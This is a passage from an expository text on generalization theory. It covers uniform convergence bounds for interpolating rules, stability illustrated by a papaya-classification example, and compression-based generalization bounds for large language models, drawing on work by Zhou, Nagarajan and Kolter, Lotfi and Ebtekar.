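Nagarajan and Kolter had already noticed that the stripped-down rule has a good bound and argued that uniform convergence could not extend that bound to the original rule. The comparison avoids this obstacle because it concerns one learned rule and new papayas drawn independently of that rule. But the analyst has to know which part of the rule is noise, and can't simply read that off the weights of a large network.

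### Rules that fit the sample perfectly

Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro suggested in 2020 that the bound should cover only interpolating rules, those with no training error, whose weight vectors have small norm. This excludes the rule learned from S', which is wrong on every example in S. The class now depends on the sample, as it always has in bounds for rules that make no mistakes on the sample.

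Zhou and colleagues studied linear regression with a few useful inputs and a very large number of weak, irrelevant ones. The learner returns the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly, including the random noise in the labels. As the sample size m grows, the learner's risk still approaches the lowest possible value, the noise variance v. They proved that no two-sided uniform convergence bound over any hypothesis class can show this.

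With Frederic Koehler, they proved in 2021 that for bell-curve inputs, every interpolating weight vector of length at most B has a risk of at most about

B² × E|x|² / m.

This bound gives the right answer. If the irrelevant inputs have total variance t, large but much smaller than m, then fitting the label noise exactly requires weights with squared length about v m / t. The useful inputs add little to either factor, so the bound is about (v m / t) × t / m = v.

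Restricting the class to interpolating rules is essential. Ebtekar and colleagues proved a conjecture of Zhou and colleagues that, over all weight vectors up to the same length, the largest amount by which true risk exceeds empirical risk grows without limit. So in this problem even one-sided uniform convergence fails for the full class, although it holds for the interpolating rules.

### Stability in the same example

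Nagarajan and Kolter suggested algorithmic stability as an alternative to uniform convergence. The papaya example shows that the kind of stability matters. If the newcomer replaces one training papaya, the score of the replaced papaya's mirror image jumps from about -28 to about 4. The 0-1 loss at that point changes from 1 to 0, so the uniform stability parameter gamma is 1, which guarantees nothing.

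Average stability measures only the change on the replaced papaya. That papaya's score falls from about 36 to about 4, and its prediction stays correct except in about 1 case in 26,000. The identity for stable learners therefore gives the true expected gap. But using it requires working out how the learner performs on a papaya it wasn't trained on, which for a deep network is close to the original problem.

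### Language models

A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. The most successful bounds for such models don't use one tolerance for the whole class. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a code that describes every possible model as a string of bits, with no string the beginning of another. If C(h) is the length of the string for model h, the union bound can give h a failure probability of delta × 2^(-C(h)), because these add up to at most delta. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for every h at once,

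L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + sqrt( (C(h) ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / (2m) ).

The margin grows with the length of a hypothesis's description, so the guarantee can be useful for a hypothesis with a short description even though the training set is far from representative for the whole class. For example, a model might have 124 million weights of 16 bits each and be trained on 10 million documents. If its description lists every weight, the margin is 8.3, which is too large to be useful when the loss is between 0 and 1. If the model compresses to a million bits, the margin is 0.19.

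In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first meaningful bounds for large language models in this way, by restricting training so that the resulting models compress well. In a second paper that year, they counted individual tokens, the units of text that a model predicts, instead of whole documents. This makes m much larger, and they obtained bounds for models with 70 billion weights. But the tokens in a document depend on each other, so the guarantee covers new continuations of passages in the training data, not new documents. The bounds also apply to the compressed model, not the original. Nagarajan and Kolter had criticized earlier bounds for the same reason, since a guarantee for a modified network doesn't explain why the original one works.

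Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that bounds like these already explain much of the puzzle. In his view, a learner can safely use a huge class if it mildly prefers simple rules. But Michael Gastpar and colleagues had proved in 2024 that when a model has many more parameters than examples, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned rule can be close to the true risk for every learner and distribution.

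Ebtekar and colleagues think it is still unclear whether existing explanations of why models don't overfit apply to practical networks, and cite evidence on both sides. Their main objection, which would hold even if the explanations did apply, is that uniform convergence doesn't guarantee a low training error or favour any particular rules. For example, if we reverse the threshold rules' answers for papayas that weigh an odd number of grams, the VC dimension is still 1, so the sample sizes are the same, but every rule in the new class gets about half of the papayas wrong. Ebtekar and colleagues prove similar results for Rademacher complexity and for the Natarajan and DS dimensions, and note that stability doesn't favour any particular rules either.

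Something else has to explain why the rules that networks prefer suit real data. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for short computer programs, with length measured relative to the information the learner already has. They prove that no predictor can do much better than the ideal version of this method unless its code contains information about the data. The ideal version is not computable, and they say the evidence that current AI systems approximate it is preliminary.

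The error of a particular network can be estimated without any theory of its class. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, describes a way to do this with only unlabelled data, by training the network twice and counting how often the two copies disagree on new inputs. In the experiments, this rate was very close to the test error.
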